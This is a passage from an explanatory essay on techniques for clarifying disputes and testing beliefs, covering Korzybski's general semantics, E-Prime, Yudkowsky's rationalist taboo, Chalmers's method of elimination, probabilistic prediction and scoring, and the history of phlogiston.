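Hayakawa also gave Yudkowsky the distinction between intensional and extensional definition. An intensional definition explains a word with other words, and an extensional one uses examples. In *Extensions and Intensions* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines someone asking what red is. One answer is that red is a colour, a colour is a property, and so on. The other is to point to a stop sign, a red shirt and some blood, and perhaps then to the sky while saying "no". He thought he had taken this example from Hayakawa but wasn't sure, and *Consciousness of abstraction* confirms that he had.

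The professor who explains "retropositional" by "alienated resublimation" gives only the first kind of definition. A student who asked for examples would at least have some novels to compare, and might find that they had nothing in common.

Pointing has its own weakness, since the same examples fit many different rules. A reader of the essay remembered a Korean woman who had spoken English for some time and correctly called stop signs and blood red, but was surprised to learn that English speakers do not call pennies red. Another reader corrected the terminology. A word's extension is everything it applies to, so pointing to a few examples is properly called an *ostensive* definition.

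Yudkowsky recommends combining words and examples. He quotes a passage in which Peirce defines lithium by telling the reader which minerals to look for, how to treat them, and what the metal will look like at the end. He compares this definition to a treasure map. Although the definition consists entirely of words, anyone who follows it will end up holding some lithium. Unlike "a kind of element", it therefore leads the reader to anticipate particular experiences.

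### What Yudkowsky added

Korzybski wanted to replace the choice between true and false with a scale of infinitely many values, but he gave no rule for moving along it after learning something new. Yudkowsky used probability instead. In *Skill*, he points out that someone who gives a claim a 75% chance also gives its denial 25%, and so is more likely to consider that the world might differ from the map.

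The comments below the essay contain evidence that this doesn't always work. One reader took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, which had asked whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was already 242,000 and rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, so it would pass the mark in about a week at that rate. Some forecasters still answered 75%. The reader suspected that they had felt sure and picked a fairly high number without picturing what would have to happen for the answer to be no.

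Yudkowsky also applied the distinction between map and territory to decisions. He describes a driver who should have reached a hotel by now and hates the thought of going back 40 miles. The driver may or may not be lost, and may or may not believe it. A driver who stops to ask while on the right road wastes five minutes, but one who is lost and refuses to believe it keeps going the wrong way. Considering all four combinations makes it harder to confuse the unpleasant belief with the unpleasant fact.

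Korzybski and Yudkowsky both use prediction as a test. Korzybski wanted to test the structure of whole languages by the predictions people made in them, while Yudkowsky asks what a particular belief leads a person to expect, a question people can ask in the middle of an argument.

### Gardner, Black and the missing experiments

The science writer Martin Gardner gave general semantics a chapter in *In the Name of Science* (1952), a book about pseudoscience. He called *Science and Sanity* a "repetitious mish-mash" of sound ideas borrowed from better thinkers, mixed with confusion and dubious neurology. He said Korzybski had contributed nothing significant to the fields he wrote about, and that his own followers had abandoned his account of how the training affected the brain. But Gardner considered general semantics a borderline case that might have scientific merit.

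Kodish, in *Changing Reputations* (2003), replies that Gardner judged Korzybski by the supposed traits of cranks, and that an argument is no worse for coming from an odd person. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaints about borrowing and neurology. Other defenders say that the book was a synthesis and need not be original. This is a better answer, and it would be enough if Korzybski had claimed only to collect other people's good ideas. But in the 1931 paper he claims that all of mathematical analysis is part of general semantics, and that neither "general sanity" nor mathematics without paradoxes is possible in languages of the old kind.

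The philosopher Max Black published a more careful critique in 1949. The linguist Allen Walker Read, a supporter of Korzybski, summarised it as charging that the theory is circular and that "abstraction" changes its meaning. The structural differential shows how both problems could arise. The parabola at the top represents atoms and molecules, which people know about only from physics, and physics is the product of many steps of abstraction. Read answered that all knowledge is circular in this way, and he has a point, since biologists use their eyes to study eyes. The charge about "abstraction" is more serious. An eye that misses ultraviolet light, a speaker who says "apple" and a passenger who decides that Tom is careless all leave something out, but by different processes, so using one word for all three explains little. Korzybski's defenders accept that the word changes its meaning from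 level to level, but they say he intended this and don't consider it a flaw.

P. F. Strawson, another philosopher, thought the subject "hardly worth Professor Black's attention", according to *Korzybski's Concept Salad* (2011). Black seems to have grown fonder of the subject. One of his students reported that on the day Korzybski died, Black gave his class a holiday in honour of "a very great man".

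The evidence that Korzybski's training works is mostly testimony. The physician Bertrand Frohman used Korzybski's methods with his patients, and one of them, a psychologist who had been six foot two at fourteen, wrote that he had cured her of crippling self-consciousness about her height. Albert Ellis, who founded one of the first cognitive behavioural therapies, acknowledged Korzybski's influence, but a trial of Ellis's therapy would not test indexing or dating. Kodish's defence names many distinguished admirers but cites no experiment comparing people who had the training with similar people who didn't. Korzybski promised better predictions, so such an experiment would not be hard to design.

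### Whether E-Prime works

D. David Bourland, a student of Korzybski's who had discovered general semantics through van Vogt's serial, went further than his teacher in the late 1940s by devising E-Prime, which is English without any form of the verb "to be". He published the idea in 1965. Advocates of E-Prime say it makes writing stronger and thinking clearer.

Avoiding "to be" does sometimes improve a sentence. A writer who cannot say "the film is boring" may write "the film bored me", which shows whose reaction it was. If "mistakes were made" is also ruled out, the writer has to think about who made them.

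E-Prime bans the wrong sentences, though, if the aim is to check words against things. It forbids "Smith is coming" and "the kettle is hot", which are easy to check and to which Korzybski's argument about identity does not apply. James French, who himself wrote on general semantics, objected in 1992 that E-Prime does not distinguish statements that break the system's principles from statements that don't. E-Prime also permits a lot of nonsense, such as "The Absolute evolves" and "Wilkinsen's novels exhibit alienated resublimation". Tom's colleague could comply by saying "Tom drives badly", which generalises from two junctions just as freely as the original. "Tom braked late twice on Tuesday" also complies, but to choose it instead, the colleague would have to ask what happened on Tuesday, which is just as easy to do in ordinary English.

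## Replacing a disputed word: the rationalist taboo

In two 2008 essays, *Taboo Your Words* and *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky described his own technique, which LessWrong members call the rationalist taboo. It bans only the word that is causing trouble, and only until people have sorted the trouble out, whereas E-Prime bans the same few words for everyone, whatever they are talking about.

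### The procedure

The name comes from Hasbro's party game Taboo, in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words on a card. The card for "baseball" might forbid "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". A player could still win by saying "what the Yankees play", which identifies the word without describing the game. Yudkowsky wants a description that would help someone who had never seen baseball, for example that people strike a thrown object with a wooden rod and then run between four safe places.

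The procedure has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, its synonyms, and any new word that would do the same job.
2. Have each person say what they mean by describing what someone could observe, or how the thing works inside.
3. Compare the descriptions to see whether any disagreement is left. If a word in one of them starts a new dispute, ban that word too.

If the two people arguing about the falling tree can't use the word "sound", one talks about vibrations and the other about hearing, and they agree about both.

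Banning a word can also expose a disagreement that the word was hiding. Suppose Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but Albert means that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock, and Barry means that he won't. They will think they agree until Socrates drinks hemlock or someone asks them what they mean. Yudkowsky guessed that many futurists who expected artificial intelligence within thirty years likewise meant different things by the term.

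Yudkowsky advises people to try thinking without a troublesome word before they follow the usual philosophical advice to define it, because a familiar word can keep them from noticing how little content a sentence has. If humans are defined as mortal featherless bipeds, for example, the argument "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal" can't help anyone predict whether hemlock would kill Socrates, because they must already know he is mortal to call him human.

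People can use the taboo by themselves. A student who goes to university "to get an education" may count every class attended as progress. If the student has to avoid the words "education", "school" and "degree", the description might become "I listen to things I already know, and later someone gives me a piece of paper." The student is then more likely to wonder whether they are learning anything. Yudkowsky says, based on his own experience, that the taboo takes more effort than defining terms but works far better.

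### James's squirrel

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes returning from a walk to find his camping party arguing fiercely about an imagined squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the other side walks round the tree to see it, but it moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between itself and the man. The party was evenly divided over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote.

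Applying the taboo means banning "go round", "circle" and "orbit". One side can then say that the man was north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. The other can say that he was never behind the squirrel or beside it, because it kept its belly towards him. Both sides accept both descriptions. They also agree on what a camera above the tree would film and what one strapped to the squirrel would film, so they have nothing left to argue about.

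James told the campers that both sides were right and both were wrong, depending on what they meant by "round". Most were satisfied, but one or two called this a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". They could have asked how English speakers use the word, but that is a question about English, which can be answered without observing the squirrel.

Critics have said that LessWrong "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) recounts offering bounties in 2020 for clear precedents. James is a partial precedent for the taboo. He separated two meanings of a phrase, whereas the taboo only requires people to describe what they think happened, without identifying meanings.

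James concluded that a dispute is idle if nobody can trace any practical difference between the two views. He quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who applied the same rule to a dispute about substances that behaved like two compounds at once. Some chemists thought a hydrogen atom was moving back and forth inside each molecule, and others thought the substance was a mixture. In 1905 Ostwald said that no experiment could come out differently depending on which side was right, and compared the chemists to people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. In 1911 Ludwig Knorr cooled one of these substances, ethyl acetoacetate, and separated it into two forms. Nobody had found a difference when Ostwald wrote, and he concluded too quickly that there was none.

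### What may be left after the ban

Suppose two neighbours argue about whether the local park is "safe", and agree to ban the words "safe", "dangerous" and "risky". One may have meant that few people are attacked there, and the other that the paths are icy in winter. If each accepts the other's claim, and neither can name an observation that would surprise only one of them, the dispute is over.

They may instead find that they disagree about a fact. If one expects about two robberies in the next year and the other expects twenty, the police figures will surprise at least one of them.

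If they both expect two robberies, they may still disagree about whether to let a ten-year-old walk through the park alone. Making the same predictions but recommending different actions is a sign that they are arguing about values, so more crime figures will not help them.

Or the neighbours may care about the word itself. Suppose the council locks parks at dusk if it lists them as "unsafe", and one neighbour wants this park on the list. To check whether this is why they are arguing, the neighbours can ask themselves if they would still care about the word if the council dropped its rule.

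Many arguments contain more than one of these. Neighbours who clear up the confusion about ice may then find they also disagree about robberies, so it is worth continuing after the first success.

### Chalmers's method of elimination

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more exact version of the procedure, which he calls the method of elimination. He says that people already use it often, though not as often as they could. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal if the two sides disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some word in it means. For example, the narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists, against the naturalist Linnaeus, that a whale is a fish, but he accepts that whales have lungs and warm blood and that other fish do not. The two men can agree about the animal even if neither can define "fish".

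To test whether a dispute over a sentence S is verbal because of a word T, the two sides stop using T and look for another sentence, S′, that they still disagree about for reasons unrelated to language. S′ must also be part of the original dispute. As a rough test of this, Chalmers asks whether the two sides, if reasonable, would both accept S if they agreed that S′ was true, and both reject S if they agreed that S′ was false. This excludes unrelated disagreements, such as one about tomorrow's weather between two people arguing about free will. If they can find no S′, the dispute was verbal, except in the case of a few very basic concepts.

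When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests adding subscripts. If one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They can then ask whether anyone needs freedom₂ to be morally responsible for what they do. If they disagree, they have found a better question than the one they started with. If they agree about that, and about how valuable each kind of freedom is, they were only arguing over which kind to call "freedom".

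Yudkowsky's rules are stricter. He tells people arguing about free will to avoid "responsible" as well as "choose", "act" and "decide". But their disagreement may be about responsibility, and a ban that wide could stop them from saying so. It seems better to begin with a short list of banned words and add "responsible" only if it causes trouble. Chalmers's subscripts do little harm as long as everyone can replace "freedom₁" with its description on request, although they look like the new labels that Yudkowsky forbids.

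Some people will say they agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂ but still want to know which is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that this can only be a question about how people use the word or concept. Someone could make the answer valuable by offering a prize for it, but the judges would still settle it by studying usage.

### Regress and bedrock concepts

In practice, people can stop replacing words once they agree, or once they have found an observation that would settle the matter. The campers, for example, did not have to define "belly". Further replacement is usually possible. Yudkowsky replaces "sound" with "acoustic vibrations", then with "pressure waves", and is prepared to replace "wave" with the wave equation, but somebody could still object to the words that explain the equation.

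Some disputes never reach such a point. Chalmers imagines two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they ban "conscious", they can argue about whether mice have experiences. If they ban "experience" and every similar word, they may agree on everything they can still say about the mouse's brain and behaviour. Chalmers doesn't think this shows they were only arguing about a word, because they may have run out of vocabulary. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would stop people from stating their moral disagreements, but they would still disagree.

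Chalmers calls a concept bedrock if it is so basic that people cannot restate their real disputes about it in more basic terms. His main candidates are the concepts expressed by "conscious", "ought" and "exists". So when people can find nothing left to disagree about, either the dispute was verbal or they have reached bedrock. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to tell which. He thinks consciousness is bedrock, but he reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought no real question about it was left once people knew what a creature could detect, report and do.

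The exception is open to abuse, since anyone who cannot explain what they mean by a word can say it is bedrock. Chalmers says this is rarely plausible. If two people disagree about whether an object is a car but agree about everything else concerning it, hardly anyone would think they had found a deep fact about cars. Anyone who claims the exception should therefore have to give a reason.

### Kokotajlo's case against "outside view"

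The squirrel dispute was easy to settle because "go round" had only two meanings and nobody's plans depended on the answer. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, examines a harder phrase. He traces the idea to an earlier paper, in which taking the outside view meant ignoring a project's details and looking at how a class of similar projects had turned out. Someone planning a new kitchen, for instance, would ask how long other people's kitchens took. This is usually called reference class forecasting.

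Kokotajlo had himself urged people to use the outside view more, after reading the research on forecasting tournaments. Two years later, recalling hundreds of conversations, he listed the things that people now did under that name:

- counting how often similar events had happened in similar situations
- extending a trend, such as the growth of the world economy
- making several estimates by different methods and averaging them by intuition
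- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as the experts in a survey or the financial markets
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a "prior", or initial probability, which might come from nothing more than intuition
- using a model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra

The meaning of "inside view" had broadened just as much. It could mean a detailed account of how something works, any model at all, expert knowledge, intuition after imagining the details, deferring to a few trusted people, or extending a trend with an argument for choosing that trend. Cotra's model was on this list too.

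So when someone said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human breadth, was unlikely soon "on the outside view", a listener could not tell what would change their mind. Someone who had counted past cases should respond to a better set of cases, and someone deferring to experts should respond to a new survey. Neither would be relevant if the idea only sounded strange to the speaker. Kokotajlo found that some speakers had a dataset and others had only a feeling that the idea was strange. He complained that people were giving this feeling the credibility that reference classes had earned. His estimate that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class is an impression, but his examples show that people used the phrase to mean different things.

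He thinks each of the methods is sometimes appropriate, and asks people to name the one they are using. But some of the replacement words he suggests are nearly as vague as the original. He warns that "on priors" has similar problems, and that people say "my model is" when they mean "I think". A speaker can make "on priors" clearer by saying whether the prior comes from past cases, a model or intuition. Replacement words are often vague like this, and the remedy is to ban the new word too.

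Kokotajlo wanted people to give up the phrase "the outside view" permanently, and some LessWrong readers thought he went too far. One reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the purpose of a taboo is to remember why a concept was useful, not to get rid of the word. The reviewer thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. Another reader still used both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either was better. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal but said a poll would be the ideal way to find out whether people had overused the phrase. Without a poll, it is safer to follow the reviewer's milder advice and ask "Which method do you mean?" each time. This gets the same information and leaves the phrase available to people who share a meaning for it.

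### Losing a useful category

Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* shows what people can lose when they replace a word. A factory worker sorts "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and furry, from "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes, because the factory wants the metal inside them. About 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, and the rest contain palladium, as rubes do. Nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, including those that contain palladium.

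Suppose the worker bans "blegg" and says "object containing vanadium" instead. This description works well for choosing a bin, but when the scanner finds palladium in a furry blue egg, the worker will wrongly expect it not to glow. "Blegg" stood for a group of features that usually occur together, and the replacement mentions only one.

The worker can avoid the mistake by asking what they want to know. They can tell which bin to use from the scan and whether the object will glow from its appearance. Once they know both, deciding whether it is *really* a blegg would not change what they expect. The word is worth using again once the argument is over, because ordinarily someone who glimpses a blue egg and thinks "blegg" can at once expect fur, a glow and probably vanadium.

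Yudkowsky makes the same point about whether atheism is a "religion". People who argue about this may want to know whether atheists reason as believers do, or whether atheism is as likely as religion to lead to violence. Those questions need different evidence, and looking up "religion" in a dictionary won't answer either of them.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Two colleagues who can both read the thermometer may still argue about whether the office is "cold". The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each colleague is arguing for a way people should use the word, though both seem to be describing the room. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that people can therefore mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree.

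This creates a problem for anyone who uses the taboo to end disputes. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a dispute "merely verbal" implies that people should declare it over. Suppose two people agree about what interrogators do when they waterboard a prisoner and what it does to the prisoner, but not about whether it is "torture". Defining torture₁ to include waterboarding and torture₂ to exclude it would not settle their dispute if the law forbids torture, because the meaning of the word then helps determine what interrogators may do. Chalmers accepts that the meaning of a word can have serious consequences, and gives "torture", "terrorism" and "marriage" as examples.

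The taboo is still useful here as a first step. With "torture" banned, the two people can ask directly whether interrogators should be allowed to waterboard prisoners. They then have to bring the word back, because it is in the law. Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, distinguish disputes about how people use a word from disputes about how they should use it. A lawyer can research how courts have applied "torture", but those rulings alone won't show what the word should cover.

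Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues, however, that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The torture example gives her view some support, because two people could agree that waterboarding should be called torture, including in law, and still disagree about whether breaking that law is ever right.

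## Turning a belief into a prediction and scoring it

Two neighbours who have stopped using the word "safe" may find that one expects two robberies in the park next year and the other expects twenty. If the police then report nine, both can say they were roughly right. To prevent this, they need to write down beforehand how likely they think different results are.

### The procedure

1. Name a rival belief. "The building is 120 metres tall" needs a competitor, such as "the building is 90 metres tall".
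2. Find an observation that is more likely if one belief is true than if the other is.
3. Write down both probabilities, and the assumptions behind them.
4. Make the observation.
5. Multiply the odds between the two beliefs by the likelihood ratio.

The second step is often the hardest, because many beliefs are too vague to predict anything. Operationalization means replacing a vague claim with one that a specified observation would settle. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *Bayesian Mindset* (2021). Someone who says that a bill is "bad for America" might mean that a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% will follow within two years. Anyone can check that prediction, but inflation sometimes passes 3% for reasons unrelated to Congress. The speaker needs to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true if the bill is harmful, and how likely if it isn't. If both probabilities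 are 40%, the prediction coming true would not be evidence against the bill.

People often say they have no number to write down in the third step. Karnofsky suggests they imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the prediction comes true, then ask themselves the most they would pay for it and the least they would sell it for. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and he would not sell one for $20. So his probability is between 20% and 80%, and he takes 50% as a starting point for research.

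### The bowling ball

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky imagines dropping a bowling ball from a building about 120 metres tall, next to a grandfather clock, and says the crash will come five seconds later. He doesn't show the calculation or consider other heights, but both are easy to add.

A falling object covers a distance of h = ½gt², so the fall takes t = √(2h/g) seconds. With h = 120 m and g = 9.8 m/s², that is √(240/9.8), or about 4.95 seconds. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second and takes another 0.35 seconds to reach the roof, so the person should hear the crash after about 5.3 seconds. If a friend thinks the building is 90 metres tall, the same calculation gives 4.29 seconds for the fall and 0.26 for the sound, or about 4.55 in total.

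Suppose they use a stopwatch, and their timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. They record the crash at 5.2 seconds. This is 0.1 seconds, or a third of a standard deviation, from the first belief's prediction, and 0.65 seconds, or about 2.17 standard deviations, from the second's. A bell curve's height at z standard deviations from its centre is e^(−z²/2) times its peak height. That comes to about 0.95 for the first belief and 0.095 for the second, so the observation is about 10 times as likely under the first belief, 120 metres, as under the second.

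If they had thought the two heights equally likely, they should now be about 91% sure of 120 metres. If a plaque in the lobby had made them think 90 metres four times as likely as 120, their odds for 120 would rise from 1 to 4 up to 10 to 4, and they should now be about 71% sure of it.

They have learned almost nothing about whether the building is 120 metres tall or 119, since a ball dropped from 119 metres would be heard only about 0.02 seconds sooner. The calculation also leaves out air resistance, which would delay the ball slightly and make the ratio somewhat smaller. They should decide before the drop whether to include it, because someone who considers air resistance only after hearing a late crash can use it to defend whichever height they prefer.

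### Scoring a series of predictions

People can judge someone's forecasts over many questions with the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster scores 0 for giving the outcome 100%, −1 for 50% and −2 for 25%. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which is a good reason not to claim certainty.

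Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, distinguishes two ways to improve. As Galef, in *16 types of useful predictions* (2015), explains, someone who feels 90% sure on some subject but is right only 70% of the time can learn to say 70%, which is better calibration. Or they can learn enough to be right 90% of the time, which is better accuracy. The logarithmic score rewards both, as ten yes-or-no predictions show:

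| Stated confidence | Correct out of 10 | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | −11.0 |
| 50% | 7 | −10.0 |
| 70% | 7 | −8.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −4.7 |

The overconfident forecaster in the first row does worse than one who says 50% every time, because each confident mistake loses them 3.3 points. Forecasters can't expect to gain by stating a probability they don't believe. The gap between two forecasters' scores on a question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the result. A ratio of 10 to 1, as with the bowling ball, gives a gap of 3.3 points.

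Calibration alone is a low standard. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Karnofsky says that most people start out badly overconfident and that training corrects this quickly. The training usually uses trivia questions, though, and Galef points out that practice on the heights of mountains won't make a person more accurate about anything else they care about.

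Good forecasters can also be wrong as a group about an unfamiliar subject. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked early results from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, had given an average probability of 2.3% to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field had given 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Under the base-2 logarithmic rule, the superforecasters' average scores about −5.4 and the experts' about −3.5. One question can't establish which group forecasts better, but this result is a reason to check which subjects a forecaster's record covers.

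### Conservation of expected evidence

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman had led a bad life, they took that as proof of her guilt. If she had led a good one, they took that as proof too, since witches try to seem virtuous. They also considered her guilty whether or not she showed fear in prison. Anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one half of each argument, but Spee had heard about enough trials to know both halves.

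Yudkowsky uses Spee's account in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) to introduce a rule of probability. Before making an observation, a person's present confidence in a belief must equal the average of the confidence they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If H is the belief and E the observation:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the neighbours are away. If they are away, there is a 95% chance that their windows will be dark tonight, with the other 5% allowing for a lamp left on a timer. If they are at home, the chance is 50%. The probability of dark windows is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Dark windows would raise the person's confidence that the neighbours are away from 90% to about 94%, and lit windows would lower it to about 47%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by the probability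 of each outcome, is 0.905 × 0.945 + 0.095 × 0.474 ≈ 0.90, the same as the initial confidence.

Someone confident in a belief should expect new evidence to raise their confidence a little most of the time and lower it a lot occasionally. Accusers who counted both a good life and a bad life as evidence that a woman was a witch couldn't have written down consistent probabilities, because if a good life makes it more likely that she is a witch, a bad life has to make it less likely.

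Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can plan to confirm a theory, only to test it. Looking at the evidence can still improve a person's decisions, even though they can't expect it to make them more confident on average. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a theorem that an informed decision has an expected value at least as high as an uninformed one. For example, someone who has promised to feed the neighbours' cat while they are away can save a trip by first looking at the windows to see whether the neighbours are home.

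### Galef's everyday predictions

Galef had long believed in making predictions but seldom made any. She blames this less on laziness than on the difficulty of finding suitable questions, since few have answers that people both care about and can easily look up. She lists sixteen kinds of questions that do, and they fall roughly into three groups.

Seven of the predictions are about the person making them: how long a task will take, how they will feel in an upcoming situation, how well they will perform, what they will get from a new activity or from a purchase, how far they can get with a problem in five minutes, and whether they will remember examples that support an impression. Six are about other people: how readers will react to a post, how someone will answer a question about themselves, whether a first impression will last, how friends will vote in a poll, whether someone will be satisfied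 with a paraphrase of their view, and which side a neutral third party will take. The other three are about what an expert source will say, whether surprising news will turn out to be true, and whether a quick search will find credible support for a claim.

A person who thinks "Bob never takes my advice" can test the belief by predicting how many counterexamples they will remember, then trying to list them. A rival belief might be that Bob takes the advice about a third of the time, but his refusals are more annoying. If the person remembers four occasions in five minutes, that is evidence against the first belief. If they remember none, that supports it only weakly, because annoying refusals are easier to recall than the times he agreed.

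Many of these predictions have no exact test. For example, people can disagree about whether a "fight" broke out in the comments under a post. Galef says the answer is usually obvious once the result is in, and she generally writes "very", "pretty" or "weakly" confident instead of a percentage. She thinks the biggest problem is that most people don't make predictions at all, so it makes sense to keep the effort low. *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* recommends the app Fatebook for the same reason, since the user only has to type a prediction and a probability and press return.

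Loose standards are good enough for noticing surprises. Galef confidently expected her friends to say that mentioning the awkwardness of a conversation makes it worse, and most of them disagreed. Loose standards are less suitable for measuring whether someone's judgement has improved, since a person who predicts fights and decides afterwards what counts as one can improve their record without learning anything. Predictions about oneself are also a weaker test, because someone who has predicted a month of exercise may keep going just to be right.

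### What phlogiston predicted

Phlogiston is Yudkowsky's historical example of a belief that gave no advance predictions. He says alchemists believed it caused fire but fitted it to each experience afterwards. In *Fake Causality*, also from 2007, he explains why people miss this. They see that fire is hot and infer that phlogiston is hot. Later they remember only the conclusion, so the theory seems to predict that fire will be hot.

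Most of the people who used phlogiston theory were eighteenth-century chemists. They held that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powdery "calx", which chemists now call an oxide. Burning drove the phlogiston out, and heating the calx with charcoal put it back. The chemist Richard Kirwan added that phlogiston was the same thing as "inflammable air", or hydrogen. If all this was right, a calx heated in hydrogen should turn into metal and use up the gas.

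In *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), Joseph Priestley reports that he placed lead calx in a vessel of hydrogen standing over water and focused sunlight on the calx with a large lens. The powder turned black and then became molten lead, while the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. When he repeated the experiment more carefully, 101 measures of hydrogen shrank to two.

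The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reports in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that the philosopher Alan Musgrave, in *Why did oxygen supplant phlogiston?* (1976), treats this as a successful new prediction. Priestley, however, writes that he had "no fixed opinion" at the time and thought it more probable that some other gas would be left over, because he supposed that hydrogen contained something besides phlogiston. The theory together with Kirwan's addition did imply the result, but Priestley hadn't committed himself to predicting it, and he was wrong about the leftover gas.

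He then tried other gases. Ammonia worked at least as well as hydrogen. Nitric oxide and nitrogen produced no metal, though he was certain that both contained phlogiston, and he explained that they held it "too obstinately" to let it go. Yudkowsky's complaint applies here, because Priestley learned which gases held their phlogiston this way only by seeing that they produced no metal. He hadn't predicted oxygen either, and admitted that he'd had no idea anyone could make air purer than the best common air. *Air and Water*, a chapter from a study of the chemist Henry Cavendish, also concludes that phlogiston chemistry could accommodate the new gases but did not anticipate them.

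Weight was a better test. Priestley expected the lead to gain weight from the hydrogen it absorbed, but he couldn't measure this because some of the calx vaporised. Antoine Lavoisier, who thought that a calx was metal combined with oxygen, pointed out that lead calx loses weight when it turns into lead. He argued that the oxygen had joined the hydrogen to make water, which Priestley had missed because he was working over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water.

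By then Cavendish had revised the phlogiston theory. He took hydrogen to be water with extra phlogiston and oxygen to be water without its phlogiston, so his version also implied that water would appear. He wrote in 1784 that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which theory was true. Chang adds that Lavoisier's theory also had failures. Lavoisier expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid and tried repeatedly to make one. He was also confident that hydrochloric acid contained oxygen, which it does not.

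Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* criticises Chang's reading of these events, but a theory can make predictions and still lose to a better one. In 1783 phlogiston theory predicted a result that might easily not have happened. Yudkowsky is therefore wrong to say that it made no predictions, though he is right about much of how its defenders argued. In his 1796 *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston, and the Decomposition of Water*, Priestley had to explain why one calx of mercury turns back into metal when heated with nothing to supply phlogiston. He answered that the mercury must have kept nearly all its phlogiston when it became a calx.

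### Common errors

Someone who fits a prediction to a known result can usually explain the opposite result just as easily. If the calx of mercury had needed charcoal, Priestley could have said that the mercury had lost its phlogiston. The simplest protection is to write the prediction down and date it before seeing the result. But a fact that people already knew can still support a theory, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, re-examined Mendeleev's predictions of gallium, scandium and germanium, and found little support for the standard account of their importance. The bowling ball's likelihood ratio would be the same if someone heard the crash first and found the architect's drawings later, but it would be worthless if they had chosen 120 metres to match the time of the crash.

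Other predictions come true whichever belief is right. Someone who takes a herbal remedy for a cold and expects to recover within ten days probably will, but so will most people who take nothing. Asking what the rival belief predicts reveals this error. Neither Lavoisier nor the chemists who held Cavendish's version of phlogiston could use the water in Priestley's vessel as evidence against the other. The theory's explanation of why metals are alike, that they all contain phlogiston, has a related fault. A reader of the LessWrong post *Lost in Innovation* objected that it doesn't predict what colour a metal will burn or explain why charcoal extracts iron from its ore but not aluminium.

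If two people see the same result and disagree about whether a prediction came true, its wording was too vague. Betting is a good way to prevent this, because both sides have to agree on terms. One of Galef's readers, who bets a dollar whenever a disagreement comes up, told a friend that a Boeing 747 burns 30,000 pounds of fuel an hour. They bet on whether it burns more than 10,000, and the reader won, since the figure was about 25,000. The result showed that the friend was too skeptical, but it didn't confirm the reader's figure of 30,000.

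People can also keep honest records but choose the wrong cases to count. Another of Galef's readers began checking who was right in disagreements, but at first counted only those in which they had tried to correct someone or had argued back. They went months without being wrong. When they began including every time someone corrected them, their accuracy "plummeted". The person betting dollars had similarly found that whoever proposes a bet usually wins it.

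## Testing beliefs about things nobody can observe

Suppose people launch a colony ship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the ship will eventually cross the cosmological horizon, beyond which no signal from it can reach Earth. People on Earth will never see any effect of what happens on board after that, so their belief that the ship still exists doesn't lead them to expect any particular experience.

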